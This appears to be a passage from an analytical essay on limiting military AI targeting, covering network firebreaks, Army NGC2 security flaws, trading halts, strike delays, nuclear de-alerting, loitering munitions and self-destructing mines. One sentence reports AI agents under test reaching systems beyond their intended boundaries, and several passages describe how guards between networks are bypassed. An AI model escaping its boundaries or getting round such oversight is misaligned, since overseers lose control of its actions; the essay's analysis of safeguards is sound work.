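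To separate analysis from weapons, the condition would have to cover where a model's output goes as well as where the model runs. For example, it could require every target the model suggests to reach a person's screen, and then pass through a guard between the networks, before any weapon's software could read it. The Pentagon would have to apply the rule to all its suppliers, because staff who found one company's terms too strict could otherwise switch to another's model. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

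Even with that rule, generals could put too much trust in a dashboard supplied by a model in the cloud. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, worries more about generals relying too much on their dashboards than about killer drones, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

### The Army's shared battlefield platform

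The US Army is joining systems that used to be separate. Its Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The applications cover radio, planning, drones and unit tracking, and the platform runs on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. Commanders have a good reason to want this, because an artillery unit that can't see where friendly infantry have moved may shell them.

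On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote an internal memo about an early prototype of NGC2, a battlefield communication system. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported that Chiulli had found "fundamental security" problems. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not "control who sees what", see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. The prototype was rated "very high risk" because of the "likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access", according to Stone. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, reported that Chiulli blamed an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

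Any of these weaknesses could defeat a firebreak inside the platform. Without access control, a planning tool might read or change data meant only for fire missions, and without monitoring, nobody would notice. If the Army can't verify the software, it can't rule out a hidden connection between planning tools and fire missions.

The Army says it has since mitigated several of the risks. Collins (2025) reports that its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the Army had worked with the developer to sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and deal with them. Stone reported that Anduril called the memo out of date. Both may well be right, since armies build prototypes partly to find such faults, but these accounts come from the buyer and the seller.

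By the summer of 2026, Army officials could describe more specific measures, telling Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform. Security teams keep scanning the software afterwards, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

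These measures address Chiulli's complaints about unverified software and, in part, about monitoring, but they deal less with who can see what. Quarantine also depends on software behaving oddly, so it may not catch a model that recommends the wrong building while running as its developers intended.

The platform's next stage shows why Anthropic doubted the boundary between cloud and edge. The Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Anduril and Palantir will provide an "edge-to-cloud data mesh". The Army is building a network to move data easily between the cloud and the edge, which OpenAI's condition treats as separate, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI's models will feed weapons through it.

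### How separation wears away

A firebreak between analysis and fire-control networks can fail even though the network diagram still shows it, for instance when both networks share data. In GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, a senior Army communications officer, described moving data from separate stores into one that AI can use. Suppose both networks read from that store, and the model has recorded the clinic there as a command post. An officer on the weapons side who looks up the building could then mistake the model's own entry for independent confirmation.

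Both networks could share the original images and reports, while software marks every conclusion that came from a model. The officer on the weapons side would then look at the evidence instead of the model's conclusion. Separating all the data would be a mistake, because separate systems hid the correction about the school in Minab.

Staff can also carry a result across the gap. If a guard holds up an urgent target, an analyst may copy the coordinates to a disc or read them out over the telephone. This skips the guard's checks, and although it puts a human in the loop, that person only transfers the data and does not review the target. Copying also adds new errors. At 400 targets a day with ten digits each, a typist who gets one digit in a thousand wrong would enter about four wrong digits a day.

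The units that run a guard can also weaken it. The unit that hosts ISSE sets its filters and can give each data path different rules. This is sensible because units handle different data, but it also lets people in a hurry loosen the rules. A brigade might exempt drone images from review during an attack. Afterward, nothing appears broken, so nobody restores the review, and the next staff treat the exemption as the normal setting. If the exemption expired automatically, someone would have to justify renewing it.

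Some complaints about safeguards are reasonable. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once while other controls run in the background. If those controls work, this is better than a strict rule that soldiers evade by leaving their tablets unlocked.

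Pressure from above may be harder to resist. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for wider access to data across security domains, and officials who must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI have little reason to defend a gap between networks that slows them down.

In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside their intended boundaries. A boundary set in software therefore needs regular testing by people who try to get past it. A data diode is hardware that lets data through in only one direction. An agent can't reverse it by changing a setting, but could still use any other route that staff have left open.

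### The price of a gap

Part of the delay comes before anyone uses the guard. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says that its X-ARBITOR guard went through months of security assessment before it joined the list of approved products. Stricter government rules for guards also affect cost, performance and procedures, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*. Slow approval of guards need not conflict with the Pentagon's demand for new AI models within 30 days of their release, because a guard checks messages rather than the models that produce them. If the message format stays the same, a military can replace the model without waiting for a new guard.

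A less obvious drawback of diodes is that the sender never learns whether a message arrived. Arnold suggests sending a file several times or to several receivers. If each transmission independently has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three copies of a file fail is one in a billion. But if the receiving computer is down for ten minutes, it misses every copy sent during that time.

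A lost nomination usually means only a missed target, but a lost cancellation is worse because it leaves the fire-control computer listing a target that the analysts have withdrawn. This is a good reason to give every nomination a short expiry time that only a new message can extend. If the link breaks, old targets then drop out of the queue.

The two networks also need their own copies of maps, unit positions and the no-strike list, and these copies can stop matching. If the analysis side adds a clinic to its no-strike list today but the update doesn't reach the weapons side until tomorrow, the weapons side treats the clinic as a permitted target until then. More frequent updates would help, and they should take priority over target nominations when traffic between the networks is heavy.

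Separation can also reduce accuracy by delaying the combination of sensor data. If two sensors have independent errors of typical size *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the best combination of their measurements has an error of

*σ* = 1/√(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

Two radars that each locate a missile to within 100 metres can together locate it to within about 71. If one report arrives 20 seconds late, the computer must estimate how far the missile has flown since, and an uncertainty of 10 metres a second in its speed adds an error of 200 metres. The late report is then accurate only to about 224 metres, and combining it with the prompt one locates the missile to within about 91 metres, hardly better than the prompt radar alone. A building doesn't move, so a late report of its position would be as useful as a prompt one.

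A 20-second delay can therefore be trivial for a planned strike but serious for air defence. The table compares it with a five-minute delay, using round figures for speed.

| Target | Speed | Distance moved in 20 seconds | Distance moved in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry on a road | 15 metres a second | 300 metres | 4.5 kilometres |
| Cruise missile | 250 metres a second | 5 kilometres | 75 kilometres |
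| Ballistic missile | 2,000 metres a second | 40 kilometres | 600 kilometres |

If a radar first detects a low-flying cruise missile at 40 kilometres, the missile arrives in 160 seconds. A guard that takes 20 seconds to pass the radar's report and another 20 to pass the order to fire would use a quarter of that time. A guard that takes five minutes to check the report would pass it on only after the missile had landed.

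Air defence can still have a firebreak, but it should go around the battery instead of through it. The radar, fire-control computer and launcher stay on one fast network, with no general-purpose AI model on it. Software on the analysis side can propose where to place the battery or which flight paths to treat as hostile, and a guard and an officer have time to check those proposals because they come hours before an attack. The battery can send its radar tracks out through a diode without slowing down. It also needs current information about friendly aircraft, too quickly for anyone to review it first, so engineers have to build one fast inbound route for those reports and keep everything else off it.

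## Trading halts as a test of deliberate delay

A guard between networks delays a strike as a side effect of checking messages. Designers can also add a delay on purpose, to give someone time to notice a mistake before the commit point. Armed forces publish little about how well such delays work, but there is some evidence from financial markets, where programs trade in thousandths of a second. Exchanges have tried pauses of different lengths, and detailed trading records show what happened afterward.

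### Five seconds in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes and quickly recovered. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced this "Flash Crash" to a program that a fund manager used to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program sold without regard to price or time, and it completed the sale in 20 minutes instead of the hours it would normally have taken. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and resold them almost at once.

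*The Flash Crash*, an academic paper on high-frequency trading, quotes the investigators' figures showing that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The CFTC explains that the software does this when stop orders could trigger one another in a cascade. A stop order is a standing instruction to trade once the price reaches a certain level. Nobody could trade during the pause, but traders could still submit orders, so buyers had time to return. Bryan Durkin, CME's chief operating officer, said in a speech a year later, *Flash Crash Conference*, that trading resumed at a slightly higher price and that the price rose by more than 40 points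 in the next three minutes.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program that had started the crash kept selling until 2:51 despite the pause, but into a rising market. The pause apparently helped because new buyers arrived during it.

The share market, which had no pause of this kind, offers a rough comparison. Durkin says that some shares kept falling for minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, and that other exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. But CME had an interest in praising its own software, and share trading differed in other ways, so nobody can say how much of the recovery the pause caused. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but might be too short another time. The cause of the crash is also still disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors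 charged a London trader with manipulating the market.

Another safeguard may have made things worse that day. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, but other exchanges did not, so orders went to markets with few buyers and weaker protections. This was an early hypothesis of the regulators, and Euromoney's *FX comment* found it fairly obvious. The same could happen in targeting if one headquarters held back a doubtful strike and a neighbouring unit with the same picture took over the target. A hold therefore needs to apply to the target in every unit's queue.

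### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had no automatic pause when its own software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the failure. A technician had installed new order-routing code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

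When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders nonstop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent this but didn't use it. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

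Once trading began, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg too. At the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $50 million if it had disconnected the router after five minutes and investigated afterwards.

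The SEC also criticised Knight for fixing only the exact fault behind each earlier incident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after it kept using test data when live trading began. A test scenario had similarly reached NORAD's live computers in 1979.

A targeting headquarters could avoid Knight's mistake by giving someone the authority to freeze the whole queue of strikes before anyone knows what is wrong. It could also compare the orders leaving a system with those that entered it, a control that Knight lacked. If staff have approved 40 strikes and the software has sent 41, the queue should stop automatically.

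### China's four-day circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. China introduced one for its whole stock market at the start of 2016. If the main index moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, prices fell to the 5% limit at about 1:13 p.m. and plunged again as soon as trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). The second limit then closed the market. On 7 January, trading lasted 29 minutes, and the authorities suspended the breaker the same day, as Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported. The market had lost more than 10% in four trading days.

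Part of the trouble may have been that traders could see the limit coming. CISI's *Circuit breakers* explains that after a fall of 4%, anyone who feared being stuck with shares during a halt had a reason to sell at once, which pushed prices towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a market with a breaker and found that price swings grow sharply near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. They say that market data support the model. However, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect in China between the 5% and 7% limits. Prices might also have fallen as far without a breaker, because investors may have thought shares were worth less.

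A halt does little about bad news that is still true when trading resumes. US exchanges halted the whole market four times in March 2020, and Hui Chen, speaking to MIT Sloan, questioned whether so many pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". According to BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers*, most academic studies describe circuit breakers as prudent but offer little evidence that they steady prices afterwards. The price limits that trigger a halt are also hard to set. China's breaker closed the market on two of the four days it was in force, while the US market-wide breaker did not trigger during the Flash Crash because prices fell slightly less than its 10% limit.

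A military that stopped all strikes after the first 300 each day might create a magnet effect, as units rushed their targets through before the limit was reached. A fixed wait for every strike would not give units this reason to rush, because it sets no daily limit.

### When a wait prevents mistakes

Suppose a fault makes an AI system recommend some wrong targets. The system makes *r* recommendations an hour, a share *p* of them are wrong, and people approve them all. Each strike takes place *B* hours after its recommendation. After *D* hours someone notices the fault and cancels every strike that hasn't yet happened. By then, only the recommendations from the first *D* − *B* hours have led to strikes, so the number of wrong strikes is about

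*r* × *p* × (*D* − *B*)

as long as *B* is less than *D*. If the wait is at least as long as the time it takes to notice the fault, there are no wrong strikes.

For illustration, let *r* be 40 an hour, close to the pace of strikes on the first day of the Iran war, with *p* at 2% and *D* at 3 hours. A two-hour wait reduces the number of wrong strikes from 40 × 0.02 × 3 = 2.4 to 0.8. When the fault is found, 80 strikes are still in the queue, of which 1.6 on average are wrong. Rechecking all 80 at 15 minutes each would take 20 person-hours.

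This calculation assumes that finding one error exposes the rest, which is plausible if they share a cause, such as a corrupted database. But if a model mislabels a single clinic as a command post, finding that error won't reveal the next one.

It also assumes that the wait does not change *D*, and this fails when people learn of the fault only from the effects of the strikes. Suppose reports of dead civilians lead to a halt *E* hours after the wrong strikes begin. A wait postpones the strikes, and so postpones the reports by the same amount. *D* is then *B* + *E*, and the formula becomes

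*r* × *p* × (*B* + *E* − *B*) = *r* × *p* × *E*.

The number of wrong strikes does not depend on the length of the wait. If *E* is 3 hours, there are 2.4 wrong strikes whether the wait is zero, two hours or a week.

A delay is useful only if someone looks for errors during it. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each recommendation can examine 4 of the 40 that arrive each hour. Even if she recognises every error she sees, she will take 12.5 hours on average to find the first, and she has about a 15% chance of finding one within two hours. Five reviewers would have a 55% chance. Lengthening the delay without adding reviewers may therefore achieve little, although software can help by sending them the most doubtful cases first.

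### What a wait costs

Some targets leave during the wait. If they stay for *m* hours on average, and the chance of leaving in the next minute is always the same, their times follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The share lost during a wait of *B* hours is then

1 − e^(−*B*/*m*).

If targets stay for four hours on average, a two-hour wait loses about 39% of them (1 − e^(−0.5)). The table uses invented average stays to show how much this share varies.

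| Average time a target stays | Lost in a 15-minute wait | Lost in a two-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 39% |
| 1 day | 1% | 8% |
| 30 days | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Over the three hours of the earlier example, the system recommends 120 targets. If they stay for four hours on average, the two-hour wait loses about 47 of them and prevents 1.6 wrong strikes. The military would also lose 39% of its targets on days when nothing was wrong with the software. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the targets. Losing 47 supply lorries may be better than hitting one school, but 47 rocket launchers that get away could kill more people than the wait saves. If the targets stay for a month, the same wait loses fewer than one of the 120.

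Real targets don't follow the formula exactly. A launcher may stay put until it fires and then leave at once. Staff may also find a lost target again the next day.

### Scharre's "flash war"

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, sees the Flash Crash as a warning about war. He set out the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, his 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so neither can test how its system will react to the other's. When the systems meet, they may respond to each other in ways nobody intended. If they respond faster than people can follow, they may do damage before anyone intervenes. A "flash war" would be a conflict that started or escalated in this way.

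Two ordinary rules are enough to start such a spiral. Alexander Velez-Green gives an example in Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015). Two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and in April 2011 the book passed $23.6 million. Reaching that price from $100 takes about 52 rounds, so the sellers would have had seven weeks to notice at one round a day, but less than a minute at one round a second.

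In the military version, one country's cyber defences trace an intrusion and automatically attack the network it came from. The other country's defences do the same, and each round draws in more networks. A wait before each counterattack would slow this spiral, just as a wait before each price change would slow the booksellers' spiral.

But an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, whereas in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A side that pauses alone stops only its own attacks. Velez-Green describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, since both countries would be better off if the attacks ended, but whichever stopped first would be exposed. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades afterwards, as they did in 2010, but nobody can undo a strike.

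Competition also discourages waiting. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries could enter an arms race in speed, in which each side automates because it expects the other to. He quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre likes the idea of a speed limit on war but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

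A flash war is still hypothetical. It requires both sides to let machines attack without human approval, and a person who takes even ten minutes over each decision slows the exchange enormously. Fully automated firing is mostly limited to defence against missiles and other fast threats, and Scharre expects it to take several decades to spread along a whole front. But an AI adviser could create part of the danger sooner, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds adds almost no delay.

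The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has proposed circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash. The lack of an arbiter matters less when the fault is on one side. Knight could have disconnected its own router without help from an exchange. An army that suspects its targeting software can likewise stop its own strikes on buildings and lose fairly little, but pausing its air defence would be far more dangerous.

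### Taking nuclear weapons off alert

The most ambitious proposal for deliberate delay in war is de-alerting, which means changing nuclear weapons or procedures so that nobody can launch for hours or days, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took US bombers and some older land-based missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took similar steps soon after. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, spent years arguing that both countries should go further.

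Officers ended the false alarm of November 1979 in about six minutes. If a launch takes a day to prepare, *B* in the formula is far longer than *D*, so an alarm like that cannot lead to a launch. The exception doesn't apply, because officers can discover the error from their sensors without launching anything.

Extra minutes can also bring new evidence. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five. According to Scharre, Petrov called the operators of the early-warning radars, which should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon but had detected none. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were even. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the false alarm.

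The risk of waiting is different here because an attacker could destroy the land-based missiles during the delay, though probably not the submarines at sea.

The main objection is that de-alerting could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to put their missiles back on alert. One begins, perhaps only as a precaution, and the other finds out three hours later. Even if the second country starts immediately, the first will have its missiles ready three hours earlier. The first may be tempted to strike in those three hours, and the second, foreseeing this, has a reason to start early too. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review gave this as a reason to keep missiles on alert. The race resembles the rush to sell before China's 5% limit, since in both cases everyone wants to act before waiting puts them at a disadvantage.

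This objection is strongest when a first strike would leave a country unable to retaliate. If its submarines stay at sea and ready, a rival gains much less by striking first. That favours de-alerting land-based missiles before submarines, and choosing methods that are slow to reverse and visible to the other side. Inspectors would have to confirm that warheads were in storage, and neither side could be sure that the other had no hidden ones. De-alerting can therefore work without an arbiter, but it requires more trust than rivals usually have in a crisis.

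### Which targets can wait

Most conventional strikes don't involve this kind of race. Delaying an attack on an enemy headquarters by a day doesn't usually allow the headquarters to destroy the aircraft assigned to attack it. The effect of a delay depends mainly on how long the target will stay. That differs between planned targeting, which deals mostly with targets already known, and time-sensitive targeting, which deals with those that may soon escape or attack.

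A 24-hour wait before striking a building that was put on a target list weeks before a war need not delay the war, because the wait can run while commanders are still preparing. This is true even of an opening attack that depends on surprise, since the wait comes before the attack. A lorry carrying rockets may allow a few minutes, enough for a second person to look at the live video, but an incoming missile allows no wait.

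A wait could have saved the school in Minab only if someone had used it to check the target against a source outside the database. For fixed targets, the wait could therefore end only when a named person has recorded the result of such a check. If nobody has recorded one after 24 hours, the strike would stay on hold.

Staff who find the delay too long can avoid it by calling a building time-sensitive. Sometimes they will be right, as when a commander they have hunted for months is inside for one evening. Software could set each target's waiting time by its type, and a senior officer would have to sign and give a reason to shorten the wait for a building. Inspectors could later check how many of these urgent buildings held someone or something that was about to leave.

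## Bombers, loitering munitions and mines: acting early, committing late

Waiting does less harm if forces use the time to get ready. An aircraft can take off as soon as staff nominate a target, before the checks are finished, provided the crew needs a further order to attack. The principle is to start reversible steps at once and delay the irreversible one. The US Air Force organised its nuclear bombers this way in the late 1950s.

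### Positive control

The U.S. Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground before anyone had decided what to do. Its 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a plan to avoid this. In an emergency, the bombers on alert would take off and head for their targets, but they would turn back at a set point on the route unless they had received a "go" word. The chief of staff called this "Fail Safe", and it later became known as positive control.

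Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* compared the procedure to the dead man's throttle on a train, which triggers an emergency stop if the driver dies and lets go. Crews were not even allowed to arm their weapons before the set point. Two crewmen and the pilot also had to authenticate the order to go on, according to the article.

Under this system, bombers that receive no order turn back, whereas in the Soviet Perimeter system silence helped to release the missiles. The difference matters because radios fail. In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, one bomber in 20 would have turned back by mistake in a real attack. Suppose instead that crews had orders to attack unless recalled, and that each of 20 bombers independently had a 95% chance of receiving the recall. The chance that at least one would miss it and attack by mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about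 64%.

Officers can keep checking while a bomber is in flight, but they must finish every check before launching a ballistic missile, which has no set point at which to turn back. Burr (2001) notes in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents, that crews could launch the new Minuteman missile in seconds but could not recall it. In July 1960, planners for the National Security Council considered a radar network that would give at most 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. They doubted that US policy would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone, and preferred to wait for sensors that detected actual explosions.

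Later accidents suggest that launching the bombers on a false alarm would have been dangerous, although the chief of staff claimed it would not carry "the slightest risk". The Air Force went on to keep some armed B-52s in the air all the time, and Burr (2010) records that B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, spilling radioactive debris in both places. These bombers were on routine patrol, not responding to a warning, but a launch on a false alarm would have exposed crews to the same kind of accident, even if a commander could still recall the bombers.

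Positive control also relied heavily on discipline. Burr cites a former Air Force pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic lock to stop its crew from arming and dropping the bombs. Bombers in the air were also closer to their targets, which suited a surprise attack as well as retaliation. Soviet officers who saw them coming could not tell which was planned.

### Waving off a loitering munition

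A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead. It circles until an operator chooses a target, then flies into it. The US company AeroVironment makes two sizes and publishes their specifications in *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025) and *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025).

| | Switchblade 300 | Switchblade 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the munition | 1.7 kg | 16.3 kg |
| Range | 30 km | Over 60 km |
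| Normal speed | 101 km/h | 113 km/h |
| Top speed | 161 km/h | 185 km/h |

Both have what the company calls a wave-off feature. An operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then attack again, according to the company's announcement in ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). Seapower reports that the feature is intended for breaking off an attack when non-combatants are too close to the target.

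AeroVironment doesn't give the number of seconds. At top speed the larger munition covers about 51 metres a second. If the video delay, the operator's reaction, the command and the turn took three seconds altogether, the operator would have to see the problem while the munition was still at least 154 metres away. Someone who stepped out of a doorway when it was 100 metres away would appear too late. Even so, the munition is a great improvement on a free-falling bomb.

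The battery also limits how long an operator can wait. The larger munition can fly for at least 50 minutes. Flying 60 kilometres at normal speed takes about 32 minutes, which leaves 18 for circling, while flying 20 kilometres leaves about 39. AeroVironment lists no way of landing a Switchblade for reuse, so an operator whose battery is running low must either attack or give up the weapon, and therefore has a reason to find a target acceptable.

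A wave-off also depends on what the camera shows. It could save people walking past a rocket launcher, but it would be much less likely to save the clinic in the earlier example, because the operator, looking from above, would see the same vehicles and aerial that misled the model.

If the radio link breaks, the operator can't wave off the attack. AeroVironment advertises encrypted links but doesn't state in either data sheet what the munition does after losing one. There are at least three possibilities. It could carry on to the target the operator chose, in which case the commit point is the moment the link fails. It could break off the attack, but then an enemy could defeat it by jamming the link. Or it could circle until the link returns or the battery runs out.

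Armies that fight under heavy jamming will be tempted to let a munition carry on after it loses its link, and the larger Switchblade already has software that can detect and classify vehicles by itself. Pentagon policy restricts weapons from choosing new targets after they lose their link, but doesn't settle whether they should continue to the original target. The sensible choice probably depends on the place, so an operator could set the munition before launch to carry on against a tank in open country but break off over a town.

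### Mines that expire

A mine has no operator to call it off, so designers have to build in a way for it to stop working. The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

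Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. If the first mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up has to disable 99% of the remaining mines.

The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that troops lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no percentages set. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. The Pentagon's interim policy goes further in one respect, requiring a design that destroys every activated mine within 30 days, whatever its type and however troops lay it (Department of War, 2025).

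Self-destructing mines have performed worse in the field than in tests. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, examined the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces scattered about 118,000 of them. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves, and none of almost 67,000 mines had stayed live in proving-ground tests. At that rate, about 12 of the 118,000 should have failed. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

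The contractor's count includes 746 mines of an anti-tank type, even though the Pentagon recorded firing only 432 of that type. Without those 746, the count is still 1,231, about a hundred times the expected total. The Department of Defense (2004) objected that GAO had confused landmines with other unexploded ordnance. That may be fair criticism of the report's long discussion of cluster bomblets, but the 1,977 were all mines. A better reason for caution is that some of them may never have armed, and the treaty's percentages cover only activated mines.

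According to the Army's field manual, 2% to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That would be 2,360 to 5,900 of the mines used in the Gulf War. The contractor's count fits the manual's estimate much better than it fits the Pentagon's claim. Even a 5% failure rate would satisfy the treaty's 30-day limit. Other Army manuals warned that the mines are less reliable on sand, snow and slopes, which may partly explain why they failed more often in the desert than in tests.

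Draining the battery doesn't remove the explosive either. Some of the contractor's former staff told GAO that they had experienced explosions with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war. They thought these mines had exploded and guessed that the heat had set them off.

An expiry time also protects only people who know about it. The protocol requires armed forces to record where they scatter mines and when the mines will destroy themselves. According to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 mine-laying missions in the Gulf War without recording them, and US ground units later found themselves inside the minefields.

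In March 2026, US-made anti-tank mines appeared in a village near Shiraz in Iran. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, report that the village is about two kilometres from the entrance to an underground missile base, and that crews can set these mines to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Iranian state media said the mines had killed several people. US Central Command would not say whether it had dropped them, and Altman and colleagues could not verify where they came from. Human Rights Watch's letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), asks whether US forces warned civilians and what they did about mines that fail.

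Richard Weir, an adviser at Human Rights Watch, pointed out in CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that the self-destruct mechanism can kill someone nearby. Staff also can't shorten the timer if they realise after an hour that they have mined a road villagers use. The Pentagon's interim policy lets the services buy systems that troops can switch on and off remotely, which would solve the timer problem but would need a radio link. A design with both a timer and a remote switch would be better, since the timer would still work if the link failed.

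### What a model's recommendation could start

AI advice can lead to many actions besides a strike. The table ranks five of them from easiest to hardest to undo. The ranking and suggested limits are a judgment, not a published standard.

| Action | How people undo it | What may remain | Could a model's recommendation start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request imagery | Cancel the request | A sensor has missed something elsewhere | Yes, up to a daily quota |
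| Move an aircraft | Order it home | Spent fuel, a crash, an alarmed opponent | Yes, within airspace that a commander has approved in advance |
| Jam a radar | Switch off the jammer | The opponent's response, and knowledge of how the jammer works | No, except against an incoming missile |
| Disable a network | Restore access | Lost data, harm to civilians who relied on it, a lost way in | No |
| Strike | Impossible after the commit point | Deaths and damage | No |

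A software gate could enforce the first two rows. Its list would contain "request imagery" and "move aircraft", with fields for the area, the number of flights and the time to return. A person would have to give a separate order before the aircraft could release a weapon.

The existence of an off switch is a poor guide to whether an action is reversible. Say that people take *D* minutes to notice a mistake and *U* minutes to undo it, and that lasting harm begins after *R* minutes. The action is reversible in practice only if

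*D* + *U* < *R*.

An operator can switch off a radar jammer in a minute, for example, so *U* is 1. But if it takes 20 minutes to discover that the model picked the wrong radar, and the other side responds after five, the jamming does its harm long before anyone stops it. Officers who suddenly lose their radar picture can't know that the jamming is meant to be temporary. They may assume that an attack is coming and fire first, or shoot at an aircraft that they can no longer identify.

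Circumstances can also change the order of the table. Sending bombers towards a border in a tense peace could be more dangerous than jamming one more radar in the middle of a war, which may provoke nobody. A commander would therefore need to review the list when a crisis begins, and shorten it if necessary.

Cyber operations deserve the most caution because an attacker rarely knows everything that depends on a network. Disabling a network is sometimes gentler than bombing the building that houses it. But a telephone exchange that serves an air-defence headquarters may also connect a hospital to its ambulances, and patients may die before service is restored. Restoring one part may not restore the rest, as the AWS outage showed.

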